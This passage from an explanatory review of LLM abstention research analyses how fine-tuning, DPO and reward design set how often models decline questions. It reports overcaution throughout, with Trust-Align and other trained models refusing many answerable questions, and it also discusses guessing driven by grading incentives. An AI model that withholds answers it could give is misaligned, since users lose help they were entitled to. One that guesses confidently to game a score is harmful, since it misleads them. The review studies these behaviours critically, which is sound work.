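Luo and colleagues deleted the selected examples, doubled their weight, or kept the questions and rewrote the responses. After each change, they retrained each model from its base version with the data in the same order. Deleting the examples or doubling their weight had weak and unstable effects, sometimes opposite to those predicted. An estimate that an example influences abstention is therefore poor evidence that removing it will change how often the model abstains.

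Rewriting the responses worked much better. Replacing them with abstentions raised abstention recall, and replacing them with offers to help lowered it. Both effects were generally larger than those from rewriting randomly chosen examples. They also generally grew as the number of rewritten examples rose from 800 to 3,200, which strengthens the case that the rewritten responses caused the change.

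The table shows, for each model, the results of rewriting whichever group raised recall the most. It includes false abstention rates because recall doesn't measure whether the models also declined more answerable questions. These rates are estimates based on the reported recall, precision and accuracy, which imply that about 45% of the test questions were unanswerable.

| Model | Recall | Precision | Estimated false abstention rate |
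|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.35 → 0.49 | 0.66 → 0.62 | 14% → 24% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.48 → 0.63 | 0.75 → 0.64 | 13% → 29% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.42 → 0.63 | 0.73 → 0.66 | 13% → 26% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.47 → 0.63 | 0.77 → 0.68 | 11% → 24% |

Accuracy here is the share of questions on which the model chose correctly between answering and abstaining. It stayed close to its original level, which is partly why Luo and colleagues describe the over-refusal as a minor penalty. But if accuracy stays the same while recall rises, each additional correct abstention comes with about one additional mistaken one, so the models became more willing to decline but hardly better at deciding when to.

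The researchers also argue that the change was targeted, because recall rose most on questions with unknown answers and on those with false premises, the two kinds they had used to select the examples. This comparison covers only unanswerable questions, so it can't rule out a spread to answerable ones.

One possible cause of the spread is that the selected questions were given generic abstentions as rewritten responses, whether or not they had answers. Many of the selected examples involved unanswerable questions, but probably not all, so the rewritten data may contain a mix much like the one Ling and colleagues blame for over-abstention.

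## How do preference data and rewards set how often a model declines?

Supervised tuning trains a model only on the responses it should produce. Preference tuning also includes a worse response to the same question, so trainers can directly penalize a needless "I don't know". Pairs that rank "I don't know" above a wrong answer make the model more likely to decline that question and similar ones, while pairs that rank a right answer above "I don't know" make it more likely to answer.

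### Why the mix of pairs matters

DPO trains directly on such pairs. Its loss for each pair is

−log σ(βm)

The margin m measures how far training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that controls how far the model moves from its starting point. The loss falls as m grows, so training on each pair raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and this effect weakens as m increases.

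Now take a group of questions that the model can't tell apart, like the two composers' birth years. Suppose a share s of the pairs are caution pairs and the rest are answer pairs. If we treat all answers as one response and let m be the rise in the log-odds of declining, the average loss is

−s log σ(βm) − (1 − s) log σ(−βm)

which is lowest when m = (1/β) log(s / (1 − s)). With equal numbers of both kinds, m is zero and the model declines as often as before. With 60% caution pairs and a β of 0.1, m is about 4.1, which multiplies the odds of declining by 58. A model that used to decline half of these questions would then decline 98% of them. With 40% caution pairs, it would decline fewer than 2%.

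In supervised tuning, a 60% share of "I don't know" targets would raise the probability of declining only to 60%. The same slight imbalance in preference pairs can, in principle, have a much larger effect. The calculation is a better guide to the direction of the change than to its size, because training usually stops well before the loss reaches its minimum and real models can partly tell the questions apart.

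### DPO and PPO after supervised tuning

Cheng and colleagues built two kinds of preference pair in 2024 for Llama 2 7B Chat, using trivia questions they had sorted into known (all ten sampled answers right) and unknown. They first trained the model on half of the data with supervised fine-tuning, then sampled its responses to the other half. For known questions, they marked one of the model's correct answers as preferred over "I don't know", and for unknown questions, they marked "I don't know" as preferred over one of its wrong answers.

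They used the pairs for DPO and for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method. The rewards for PPO came from a second model trained on the pairs. The table shows the TriviaQA results as percentages of all test questions.

| Training | Right answer | Declined an unknown question | Wrong answer, or declined a known question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 28.6 | 46.2 | 25.2 |
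| With DPO | 39.3 | 38.6 | 22.1 |
| With PPO | 35.9 | 40.6 | 23.5 |

DPO brought back 10.7 points of right answers and PPO 7.3, while both models declined fewer unknown questions.

After supervised tuning alone, the model declined known questions in 19.2% of the test. Only 45% of the test questions were known, so it declined about 43% of the questions it had always answered correctly. We can roughly estimate the same rate for the DPO and PPO models by assuming that all three models were equally accurate on the unknown questions they attempted and never wrong on the known ones. On those assumptions, the DPO model declined about 24% of the known questions and the PPO model about 30%, both well below 43% but still high.

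Some of the improvement may come from how the preference pairs treat questions the model sometimes gets wrong. When the model answers a question correctly nine times out of ten, the supervised target is still "I don't know", but the preference pair only ranks declining above the one wrong answer.

Some of the improvement, however, came only from the model answering more often. On Natural Questions, which the model hadn't trained on, DPO raised right answers from 15.9% to 20.9%, but refusals of unknown questions fell from 54.0% to 45.6%, so the combined score dropped from 69.9% to 66.5%. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of adding DPO, because the supervised-only model trained on the whole dataset, while the DPO model had supervised tuning on only half of it.

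### How rewards set the threshold

In reinforcement learning, the trainer can set the threshold for answering through the rewards. With +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, Chow's rule puts the break-even confidence at 50%. If a wrong answer costs c and an abstention earns a instead of 0, answering pays when the probability p of being right satisfies

p > (a + c) / (1 + c)

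A bonus for abstaining therefore raises the threshold, just as a larger penalty for errors does.

| Right | Abstained | Wrong | Break-even confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | −1 | 0% |
| +1 | +0.1 | 0 | 10% |
| +1 | −0.5 | −1 | 25% |
| +1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| +1 | +0.5 | −1 | 75% |
| +1 | 0 | −3 | 75% |

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested three of these settings. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with search results included in the prompt. Right answers always earned +1 and wrong ones −1, and only the reward for abstaining changed.

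| Reward for abstaining | Break-even confidence | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The model declined more as the reward rose, as the formula predicts. Moving from −0.5 to 0 cost 1.1 points of right answers and removed 7.5 points of wrong ones, so the model would have got only about 13% of the newly declined questions right. Moving from 0 to +0.5 cost 6.1 points of right answers and removed 3.6 points of wrong ones, which means that about 63% of those newly declined questions would have had right answers. That is a good decision at a break-even confidence of 75% and over-abstention at 50%. (These are net differences between separately trained models, so the percentages are rough.)

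Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining gives the best balance, because it produces the highest "truthfulness" score. But that score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which is what the +1, 0, −1 reward trains the model to maximize. If an abstention also earned half a point in the score, the model trained with the +0.5 reward would come first, with 51.6 against 49.2. The experiment shows that trainers can choose the threshold, but it doesn't establish which one is best.

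*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same kind of control on mathematics problems. Moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without severely hurting performance, particularly in larger models.

### How a model can get stuck abstaining

Wei and colleagues trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to the same question and compares each one's reward with the group's average. Specifically, each response gets an advantage of

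(reward − group average) / group standard deviation

and training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the +1, 0, −1 reward puts the abstentions above average, so the model learns to abstain. A binary reward of +1 for right answers and −1 for everything else gives every response in that group the same score, so the model learns nothing from it.

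Wei and colleagues say that groups with at least one right answer discourage abstention, and the share of abstentions in those groups did fall during their training. But training can still reinforce abstentions in such a group, because an abstention earns 0, which is above the group's average whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones. In a group of eight with one right answer, five wrong answers and two abstentions, the average is −0.5, so training reinforces the abstentions, though less than the right answer.

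This can trap a model that is rarely right early in training. If it gets 10% of its attempts right, wrong answers outnumber right ones in most groups, and training makes it more likely to abstain on nearly everything. It then produces fewer of the right answers it needs to learn from. Eight attempts at a question give it a 57% chance of at least one right answer, but if it abstains 90% of the time, that chance falls to about 8%. Once all eight responses are abstentions, their rewards are identical, so the question has no further effect on training. The model may then keep declining questions it could have learned to answer.

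Wei and colleagues normally used a language model to judge whether answers were right. When they replaced it with a simple rule-based check, the trained model declined about 96% of the CRAG questions and got almost none right. They say the language model is better at recognising partly correct answers. A rigid check probably marks many acceptable answers as wrong, which makes a model look less accurate than it is. Bad grading can therefore cause over-abstention even when the reward values are sensible.

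Caution early in training can be temporary. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, trained MiMo-7B, an open model from Xiaomi, with +1 for a right answer, +0.1 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer. On TriviaQA, its wrong answers fell steeply in the first 40 training steps while its right answers barely increased. The right answers began to climb only after the wrong ones levelled off. The two final versions got 43% and 46% of the questions right, up from 36.5% before training.

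The low break-even confidence of 10% may have helped, because the model had little to gain by declining questions it had a fair chance of getting right. The outcome was different on SimpleQA, a harder test. Before the same training, Qwen3-4B got 2.7% of the questions right and 70.6% wrong. Afterward, one trained version got 0.7% right and 5.0% wrong, leaving about 94% unanswered. Declining was the correct choice on average, even at a 10% threshold, because fewer than 4% of the original attempts were right. But the model also lost most of its few right answers.

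### Binary and three-valued rewards compared

The TruthRL experiments mainly compare the binary reward with the three-valued reward of +1, 0 and −1. The table gives the CRAG results for Llama 3.1 8B with retrieved documents. It also includes a refusal-aware supervised model, which was trained to answer "I don't know" to questions where none of 256 sampled answers was right.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
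|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Refusal-aware supervised tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% |
| Binary reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-valued reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

The binary reward produced the most right answers and almost eliminated abstention. Compared with it, the three-valued reward lowered the share of right answers by 3.7 percentage points and the share of wrong answers by 20.1. If the other answers stayed the same, the model would have got only about 16% of the newly declined questions right, so it was highly selective about which questions it declined.

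Wei and colleagues repeated the comparison with two models on four tests, with and without retrieved documents. The same calculation gives between 9% and 35% across the 16 combinations, all below the break-even confidence of 50%. These are averages, so some declined questions could still have been above 50%.

Even so, the three-valued reward sometimes led to far fewer right answers. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several steps, Qwen2.5 7B with retrieved documents got 22.8% right after training with the binary reward and 8.4% after training with the three-valued one. Its wrong answers fell from 72.2% to 9.0%. The three-valued reward is much better if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, but worse for a user who can easily check the answers and wants as many correct ones as possible.

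Wei and colleagues say that their model abstains only when it lacks knowledge. As part of their evidence, they report that it declined 84.5% of a set of hard questions that almost no method answered correctly. Those questions can't reveal much over-abstention, because declining them could lose hardly any correct answers.

Grade-school maths problems are a more informative test, since the models had trained only on CRAG. Before either kind of training, Llama 3.1 8B answered 83.0% of these problems correctly. After refusal-aware supervised tuning, it declined 91.3% and got 2.4% right. After training with the three-valued reward, it declined 2.7% and got 84.6% right. Supervised tuning on CRAG had made the model decline maths problems it could easily solve, while reinforcement learning had not.

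Two further attempts to encourage abstention worked less well. In one, if all 256 answers sampled for a question before training were wrong, declining it earned +1 and any other response earned −1. On CRAG, right answers fell from 56.6% to 54.6%, and wrong ones rose from 19.4% to 21.9%. Wei and colleagues think the labels went out of date as the model learned, which is the same problem as the dynamic conflict in supervised tuning.

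They also tried DPO. After one round, the model declined 5.8% of CRAG questions, slightly fewer than before training. After three rounds, each with new pairs, it declined 13.0%. On MuSiQue, it declined 52% of questions after the third round but 34% after the fourth, so the effect was unstable. These results don't conflict with those of Cheng and colleagues, whose DPO made an over-cautious model answer more, because this model rarely declined before training.

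### Separate rewards for unanswerable questions

The three-valued reward treats every abstention alike. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, instead made the reward depend on whether the question has an answer. They tuned Qwen2.5 3B Instruct on 4,600 examples with reasoning written by a larger model, DeepSeek-V3, then trained it with reinforcement learning on maths problems, about 30% of them unanswerable. The reward for the response was as follows, with one more point for correct formatting.

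| Response | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | +1 | – |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" with the right explanation | −1 | +1 |
| "I don't know" with a wrong explanation | −1 | +0.3 |

The explanation has to identify what is missing from the question, and a small language model checks it against a reference. On an answerable question, declining gets a lower reward than a wrong answer, so a model should always guess if it assigns no probability to the question being unanswerable. Otherwise, whether it should decline depends mainly on that probability. For example, if the model has a 50% chance of solving the problem when it is answerable, declining has the higher expected reward once the probability that it is unanswerable exceeds 60%. That threshold rises to about 83% if the model can't explain what is missing. The reward therefore trains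 the model to notice defects in a question, and gives it no reason to decline a sound question that is too hard.

On Abstain-Test, the paper's own test, the trained model declined 68.1% of unanswerable questions, up from 9.4%, and correctly explained what was missing in 55.1%, up from 0.6%. False refusals, meaning refusals of answerable questions, rose only from 18.8% to 20.4%, and accuracy on those questions rose from 48.8% to 57.2%.

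Liang and colleagues conclude that the gains don't come at the expense of answerable questions. Their other experiments suggest that there was a cost.

| Version | Accuracy on answerable questions | False refusals | Unanswerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% |
| No unanswerable training data | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% |
| Supervised tuning only | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% |
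| Reinforcement learning only | 53.3% | 12.5% | 65.1% |
| No penalty for false refusals | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% |
| Full method | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% |

When trained without unanswerable questions, the model almost never declined and was 10.3 points more accurate than with the full method. The share of answerable questions it declined was 19.9 points higher with the full method. If these extra refusals explain the whole loss of accuracy, the model would have got about half of those questions right. They may not explain all of it, because the model trained without unanswerable questions also had more practice on answerable problems. Still, the full method's rise in false refusals over the original model looks small partly because the original model already declined nearly one in five answerable questions.

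Without a penalty for false refusals, the model declined 36.2% of answerable questions. Adding the penalty lowered that to 20.4% and raised accuracy by 11.1 points, so the model got about 70% of the newly attempted questions right. But the share of unanswerable questions it declined also fell, by 14.3 points.

Reinforcement learning without the supervised stage produced fewer false refusals than the full method (12.5%) and declined almost as many unanswerable questions. But it correctly explained what was missing in only 8.5% of them. Some of the full method's over-abstention may therefore come from the supervised examples that taught it to give these explanations. The test questions come largely from the same datasets as the supervised examples, so these results are weak evidence about unfamiliar kinds of question.

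### When guessing pays

Many tests and rewards treat an abstention as no better than a wrong answer, which pushes models to guess rather than decline. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues argue that such grading is the main reason models still confidently state falsehoods after training. Most tests that developers use to compare models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at someone's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so on average it scores higher than "I don't know".

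Kalai and colleagues imagine two models with the same knowledge, where one abstains when unsure and the other always guesses. If each can answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly without guessing, and 10% of guesses are right, the guessing model scores 640 and the abstaining model 600, but the guessing model also makes 360 false statements. They think a few extra hallucination tests can't outweigh the incentive to guess while the main tests keep rewarding it.

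The training experiments support this argument about incentives. The binary reward cut Llama's abstentions on CRAG from 7.7% to 0.2%, and training on answerable questions alone cut false refusals in Liang and colleagues' model from 18.8% to 0.5%. The effect was weaker in the Tülu 3 models, where abstention recall fell by only one or two points after training with verifiable rewards. Preference tuning and reinforcement learning can therefore make a model decline too much or too little, depending on what they reward.

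### Abstention that depends on the prompt

Training with a reward can also lead a model to abstain only when instructed to. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues included an instruction to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions, but only in half of the training prompts. When they tested the model without the instruction, it declined none of the unanswerable questions, so its accuracy on them dropped to zero.

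This suggests that some trained abstention depends on the wording of the prompt rather than on what the model knows. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning can only reward responses the model produces. If the model never says "I don't know" in the half of training that omits the instruction, training can't reinforce that response there.

Wang and colleagues describe the experiment only briefly and don't say which of their models they used, so the experiment needs repeating. Their main results also show that a model trained to decline one kind of question can decline other kinds too. After the main training, Qwen3-4B declined about 30% of the questions in FactScore, a test that calls for long factual answers, although its training had rewarded refusals only on short questions.

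Wang and colleagues recommend that developers explicitly instruct the model in the system prompt to admit ignorance. That may restore the abstentions users want, but in Moon's experiments, a prompt that named abstention as an option also made models decline nearly every answerable question. Wang and colleagues measured only unanswerable questions here, so it isn't clear whether removing the instruction would also have stopped the model from declining questions it could answer.

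## How much accuracy does abstention training cost?

Training a model to abstain can more than halve its overall accuracy. The clearest evidence comes from *DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026), which compared three models trained to abstain with their original versions. The two trained with a method called Trust-Align declined more than half of the answerable questions and lost far more accuracy than the third, Abstain-R1.

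### A test built from new Minecraft content

DeclineCraft has 1,000 questions about the video game *Minecraft*, 700 answerable and 300 unanswerable. The game keeps gaining new items, creatures and rules, and players document them on a wiki. Thakur and colleagues saved the wiki's 2,642 pages as they stood on 31 March 2025. The answerable questions are about facts in those pages, and the unanswerable ones are about facts in 170 pages that players created later.

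A language model wrote the answerable and unanswerable questions in the same way. It made up a short scenario from old passages, received a related passage from either the old or the new pages, and asked about one fact in that related passage. One unanswerable question describes a player jumping a horse over a fence gate and asks how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The old pages list leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor, but copper came later. A second language model checked every question against the old pages, and the researchers reviewed all the unanswerable ones by hand.

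The tested model receives each question with five passages from the old pages, chosen by a search system that matches both keywords and meaning. For 91.0% of the answerable questions, the five include the passage that the question came from. The prompt also lets the model use its own knowledge, and gives it a set reply for when neither source has the answer.

A language model sorts the replies into abstentions, attempted answers and premise denials, which claim that the thing in the question doesn't exist. For example, Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armor was not a recognised item and would therefore provide 0 armor points. On unanswerable questions, only an abstention counts as correct, because the tested model has no basis for claiming that the item doesn't exist. On answerable questions, a premise denial counts as a wrong attempt. Thakur and colleagues call abstention recall the "correct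 abstention rate".

Three other language models graded the answers to the answerable questions as right (1), partly right (0.5) or wrong (0). Overall accuracy is the average grade, with abstentions scoring 0. The three graders' averages differed by up to 12 percentage points, so the absolute figures are rough. Comparisons between models are more reliable, since the same graders scored every model.

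### How Trust-Align works

*Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions* (Song, Sim and colleagues, 2024) introduces Trust-Align for systems that must answer only from retrieved documents. A question counts as answerable if the documents support at least one claim in the reference answer. If they support none, the model should refuse, even if it could answer correctly from pretraining.

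Song and colleagues took about 10,000 questions from three existing datasets and paired them with different mixes of relevant and irrelevant documents, which gave about 70,000 pairs. To make a question unanswerable, they chose documents that resembled the useful ones but didn't contain the answer.

Each pair then needed a preferred and a rejected response. For answerable questions, GPT-4 wrote the preferred response from the reference claims, with citations. For unanswerable questions, the preferred response was a standard refusal. To get realistic rejected responses, Song and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the source datasets and ran it on all 70,000 pairs. About 41,000 of its responses had faults, such as missing claims, bad citations, unsupported answers or needless refusals. The researchers kept roughly the worst half and used the resulting 19,000 preference pairs for DPO.

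The training data penalises needless refusals as well as unsupported answers, but the faulty responses included 13,067 unsupported answers and only 8,786 needless refusals, a ratio of about 60 to 40. If the final pairs kept that ratio, DPO would tend to make a model decline whenever it couldn't tell whether the documents contained the answer.

### The loss on DeclineCraft

Thakur and colleagues tested two Trust-Align models, based on the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5.

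| Model | Abstention recall | Attempt rate | Overall accuracy | Accuracy when attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 35.7% | about 98% | 49.1% | 50.3% |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 43.6% | 22.7% | 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57.0% | about 96% | 57.9% | 60.5% |
| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7% | 42.7% | 24.5% | 57.4% |

(The attempt rates for the original models are overall accuracy divided by accuracy when attempted.)

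Both trained models declined nearly nine in ten unanswerable questions but answered fewer than half as many questions correctly as before. The 3B model abstained on 268 unanswerable questions and 395 answerable ones, so its abstention precision was 268 / (268 + 395), or about 0.40. The 7B model abstained on 269 and 401, for about the same precision. Declining every question would give a precision of 0.30. If only one question in ten were unanswerable, the 3B model's precision would fall to about 0.15.

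### Withheld answers and lost knowledge

Overall accuracy can fall because a model withholds correct answers or because training makes its answers worse. Withholding probably caused nearly all the loss here, since accuracy when attempted (the last column of the table) rose by 1.9 points for the 3B model and fell by 3.1 points for the 7B model. If only the 3B model's attempt rate had changed, falling to 43.6%, its overall accuracy would have been 21.9%, slightly below the actual 22.7%.

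But this compares different sets of questions. The original model's 50.3% covers nearly the whole test, while Trust-Align's 52.2% covers only the questions it attempted, which were somewhat easier. Thakur and colleagues also report that on the questions Trust-Align declined, the original 3B model scored 43.2% and the original 7B model scored 52.4%. Together with the overall averages, these figures imply that the original models scored about 56.7% and 65.3% on the questions Trust-Align attempted. Trust-Align scored 52.2% and 57.4% on those questions, so its answers did get a little worse.

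| Loss of overall accuracy, in percentage points | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| From withheld answers | 24.4 | 30.0 |
| From worse answers to questions still attempted | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Total | 26.4 | 33.4 |

Withheld answers therefore account for about nine-tenths of the loss. The rest isn't necessarily lost knowledge, because Trust-Align also trains a model to leave out anything the documents don't support, which can make an answer less complete even when the model could still supply the missing part.

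The Trust-Align models were only slightly more likely to decline questions that the original models got wrong. If the original 3B model had declined 395 answerable questions at random, it would have lost about 194 right answers, counting two partly right answers as one right answer. Trust-Align 3B withheld about 171. For the 7B model, the figures are 232 and 210. The declined questions were also only slightly harder than average for the other models in the study, which averaged 65.7% on the questions that Trust-Align 3B declined and 68.5% on all the answerable ones.

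### How costly would errors have to be?

Under Chow's rule, a model should decline when the penalty for an error is more than p / (1 − p) times the value of a right answer, where p is the chance of being right. Treated as probabilities, the graders' average scores give a p of 0.432 for the questions that the 3B model withheld and 0.524 for the 7B model. Withholding those answers is therefore worthwhile only if the penalty for an error is more than about 0.76 times the value of a right answer for the 3B model, or 1.10 times for the 7B model. These are averages over hundreds of questions, and the threshold for some individual questions is much lower or higher.

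Models trained with Trust-Align avoided many errors on unanswerable questions but gave slightly worse answers to the questions they still attempted. Including both effects changes the comparison. The table shows how heavily errors would have to be penalized for each trained model to beat its original. Any reply to an unanswerable question other than an abstention counts as an error.

| Share of unanswerable questions | 3B | 7B |
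|---|---|---|
| 30%, as in DeclineCraft | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 0.79 | 1.44 |

A user who considers an error three times as bad as a right answer is good would prefer both trained models to the originals, though neither is a good system for that user. Even when errors and right answers have equal weight, the 3B model scores below zero on DeclineCraft both before and after training, so a system that declined every question would do better. The original models are clearly better for someone who can easily check an answer and loses little when it is wrong.

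The 7B model needs a higher error cost than the 3B model because, before training, it answered more questions correctly and already abstained on 57.0% of the unanswerable ones.

### Did the test break Trust-Align's rules?

Trust-Align teaches models to refuse when the documents lack the answer, but DeclineCraft also accepts answers from the model's own knowledge. Some refusals that count as mistakes in this test may therefore be what the training was meant to produce. Thakur and colleagues acknowledge this and say they measured how well the method transfers to their setting, not how well it does what it was designed to do.

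Missing passages explain only a small part of this result. The passage a question was based on was missing in 9% of cases, or about 63 of the 700 answerable questions. Even if Trust-Align 3B had declined all 63, it would still have declined about 332 of the other 637, or 52%. On the same assumption, the 7B model would have declined 53%. Some of these questions may require a small inference beyond the passage, and a model trained to stick to the documents could reasonably decline to make it.

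Small models also answer few *Minecraft* questions correctly without the passages. Qwen3 4B, which is close in size to the 3B model, scored 60.1% with them and only 12.3% without them. Trust-Align is therefore unlikely to have lost many right answers by relying only on the passages.

Song and colleagues' own tests are further evidence, because in them whether a question is answerable depends only on the documents. They report the share of questions each model answered and the average of two F1 scores, one for refusing and one for answering. These two figures are enough to calculate how many answerable questions each model declined. For Llama 3.2 3B, the same calculation gives the 89.0% attempt rate that they report directly. The training questions came from ASQA, QAMPARI and ELI5, while ExpertQA was new to the models.

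| Answerable questions declined | Qwen2.5 3B | Trust-Align 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Trust-Align 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 66% | 39% | 3% | 29% |
| QAMPARI | 60% | 16% | 15% | 38% |
| ELI5 | 12% | 66% | 2% | 57% |
| ExpertQA | 21% | 63% | 5% | 50% |

After training, the 7B model declined far more answerable questions on all four tests, including half of those in ExpertQA. The 3B model declined fewer on two tests, where it had declined most answerable questions before training, and far more on the other two. So Trust-Align can cause over-abstention even by its own documents-only rule.

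These rates probably overstate the problem somewhat. A question counts as answerable if the documents support just one claim in the reference answer, and ELI5 and ExpertQA answers have three claims. Refusing when the documents cover only a third of the answer isn't unreasonable.

A rule to answer only from the documents lowers accuracy much more when the search often misses the right passage. In a separate experiment, Thakur and colleagues gave six open models one passage per question and RefusalBench's instruction to answer only from the context. The models declined 33% to 78% of the answerable questions, depending on the model and its settings, compared with 5% to 19% under the usual DeclineCraft prompt. But only 46% of the passages were the ones the questions were based on, so a model that always followed the instruction might have had to decline about half the questions. The right passage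 was missing far less often in the main test, and following the rule can't explain most of Trust-Align's refusals there.

### Smaller losses in other models

Abstain-R1, the 3B model trained to abstain with reinforcement learning, had an abstention recall of 87.7% on DeclineCraft, close to Trust-Align's. But it attempted 73.1% of the answerable questions, and its overall accuracy was 44.9%, only 4.2 points below the original model's 49.1%. Its abstention precision works out to about 0.58.

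Much of the change came from Abstain-R1's prompt template. When Thakur and colleagues gave that template to the original Qwen2.5 3B, the model's recall rose from 35.7% to 75.7% and its attempt rate fell from about 98% to 75.9%. Training accounts for only the remaining changes of 12 points in recall and less than 3 points in attempt rate. Abstain-R1's tradeoff is much better than Trust-Align's, but we can't attribute the 4.2-point loss of accuracy to training alone.

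Abstain-R1 also scored about 61% on the questions it attempted, compared with 50.3% for the original model with the usual prompt. It may have been more likely to decline questions it would have gotten wrong, or reasoning before answering may have improved its answers. Either would help explain why it lost so little accuracy while declining so many more questions.

Gemini 2.5 Flash shows a similar loss without special abstention training. The researchers ran it with and without thinking (extended reasoning before the answer).

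| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention recall | 87.7% | 73.7% |
| Attempt rate | 78.7% | 96.0% |
| Overall accuracy | 56.8% | 69.7% |
| Accuracy when attempted | 72.2% | 72.6% |

Accuracy when attempted was almost the same in both settings, so the 12.9-point difference in overall accuracy came from how often the model declined. With thinking, it attempted 17.3 points more of the answerable questions. If its other answers stayed equally accurate, it got about 75% of the additional ones right, slightly more than its average. Without thinking, then, the model was declining questions that were no harder than the ones it answered. (It may have needed the extra reasoning to answer some of them.)

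One question asked which mob (creature) would make an attacking cave spider run away. According to the first passage, cave spiders are scared of armadillos. Gemini, run without thinking, replied that the context didn't contain the answer and that it needed information about which mobs scare cave spiders.

The contrast is unusual. Across the 13 models that Thakur and colleagues ran with retrieval, both with and without thinking, thinking lowered abstention recall by only 0.9 points on average, and recall rose in some models and fell in others. Every other model without special abstention training attempted at least 92% of the answerable questions, with or without thinking.

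High recall is possible without losing this much accuracy. Gemma 4 31B without thinking abstained on 83.3% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 95.7% of the answerable ones, with an overall accuracy of 69.5%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Gemma is much larger than the trained models and also helped check the questions and grade the answers. Retrieval also raised average recall from 17.1% to 56.4% and the average attempt rate from 90.6% to 97.3% across 27 models, some of which were run both with and without thinking.

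Thakur and colleagues conclude that abstention training moves models along the trade-off between attempting answerable questions and declining unanswerable ones, without improving on it. The evidence for this is weak in Trust-Align's case, because no other model attempted so few questions. Random refusals offer a simpler comparison. If the original 3B model had declined questions at random until it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones, its recall would have been about 71%, well below Trust-Align's 89.3%. For the 7B model, recall would have been about 81% with random refusals, compared with 89.7% for Trust-Align. Trust-Align therefore taught the models something about which questions lack an answer, but they still declined far too many answerable ones.

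### One example in a prompt

A model can also answer fewer questions correctly without any change to its weights. In *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports*, 13 models had to copy the answer to a question from a radiology report or mark the question unanswerable. Physicians wrote the questions from the scan referral without seeing the report, so 154 of the 614 questions were unanswerable.

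The researchers first put two answerable examples in the prompt, then added an unanswerable one: a question about gallbladder stones, paired with a report of a bile duct stone in a patient who no longer had a gallbladder. With the third example, the models declined an average of 14.2% of answerable questions, up from 10.5%, and answered 14.3% of unanswerable ones, down from 17.1%.

Answers were scored by their word overlap with the reference answer (F1), and a correct abstention scored 1. The average score over all questions fell by 0.0126. The researchers split this change into two parts, much like the split between withheld answers and worse answers in Trust-Align. Changes in the decision to answer or abstain contributed −0.0127, which accounts for the whole loss. Answerable questions that the models attempted both times contributed +0.0001, so the models were just as good at finding answers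 as before.

The 272 answers that the models newly withheld had been nearly as good as the ones they kept, with an average F1 of 0.701 against 0.745. After adjusting for differences between models, the gap was 0.035. The 95% confidence interval included zero, but the gap could have been as large as 0.084, so the models may have been slightly more likely to withhold worse answers. Still, about three-quarters of the withheld answers had an F1 of at least 0.5, and the models withheld roughly three of these for each false answer they stopped giving.

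The example seems to have made the models more willing to decline in general, without helping them recognise their weak answers. Needless abstentions rose in 12 of the 13 models, while false answers fell in only seven. Llama 4 Scout accounted for 34 of the net reduction of 55 false answers.

The study used only one unanswerable example, always in the last position. Its question was closely related to the report, which did mention a stone. An example in which the model declines such a question may lead other models to decline whenever the wording doesn't match exactly. An example about something the report never mentions might cause fewer needless abstentions, but the researchers didn't test one.

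## What reduces needless abstention without bringing back wrong answers?

The extra example in the radiology prompt made models decline more often without helping them choose which questions to decline. Changes that make models decline less often, such as a lower reward for abstaining, don't help them choose either, so they bring back wrong answers along with the right ones the model was withholding. Filtering the training data, as CRaFT does, also mostly traded right answers for fewer wrong ones. All of these changes move the threshold for answering. To reduce needless abstentions without adding errors, a model has to know more answers or get better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

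Models seem to differ much more in their thresholds than in this ability. In the Arctic test by Wilcox and colleagues, abstention on questions that included the right option ranged from 0% to 63.0% across the eight models. It was about 6% for the two Gemini models and 36.1% to 48.5% for the Claude models. Removing the right option raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average, and the rise was statistically significant for just two models.

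### Ranking ten answers by confidence

Suppose a model answers ten questions, and a program gives each answer a confidence score. The operator shows the highest-scoring answers and withholds the rest. The table lists the answers from highest to lowest score.

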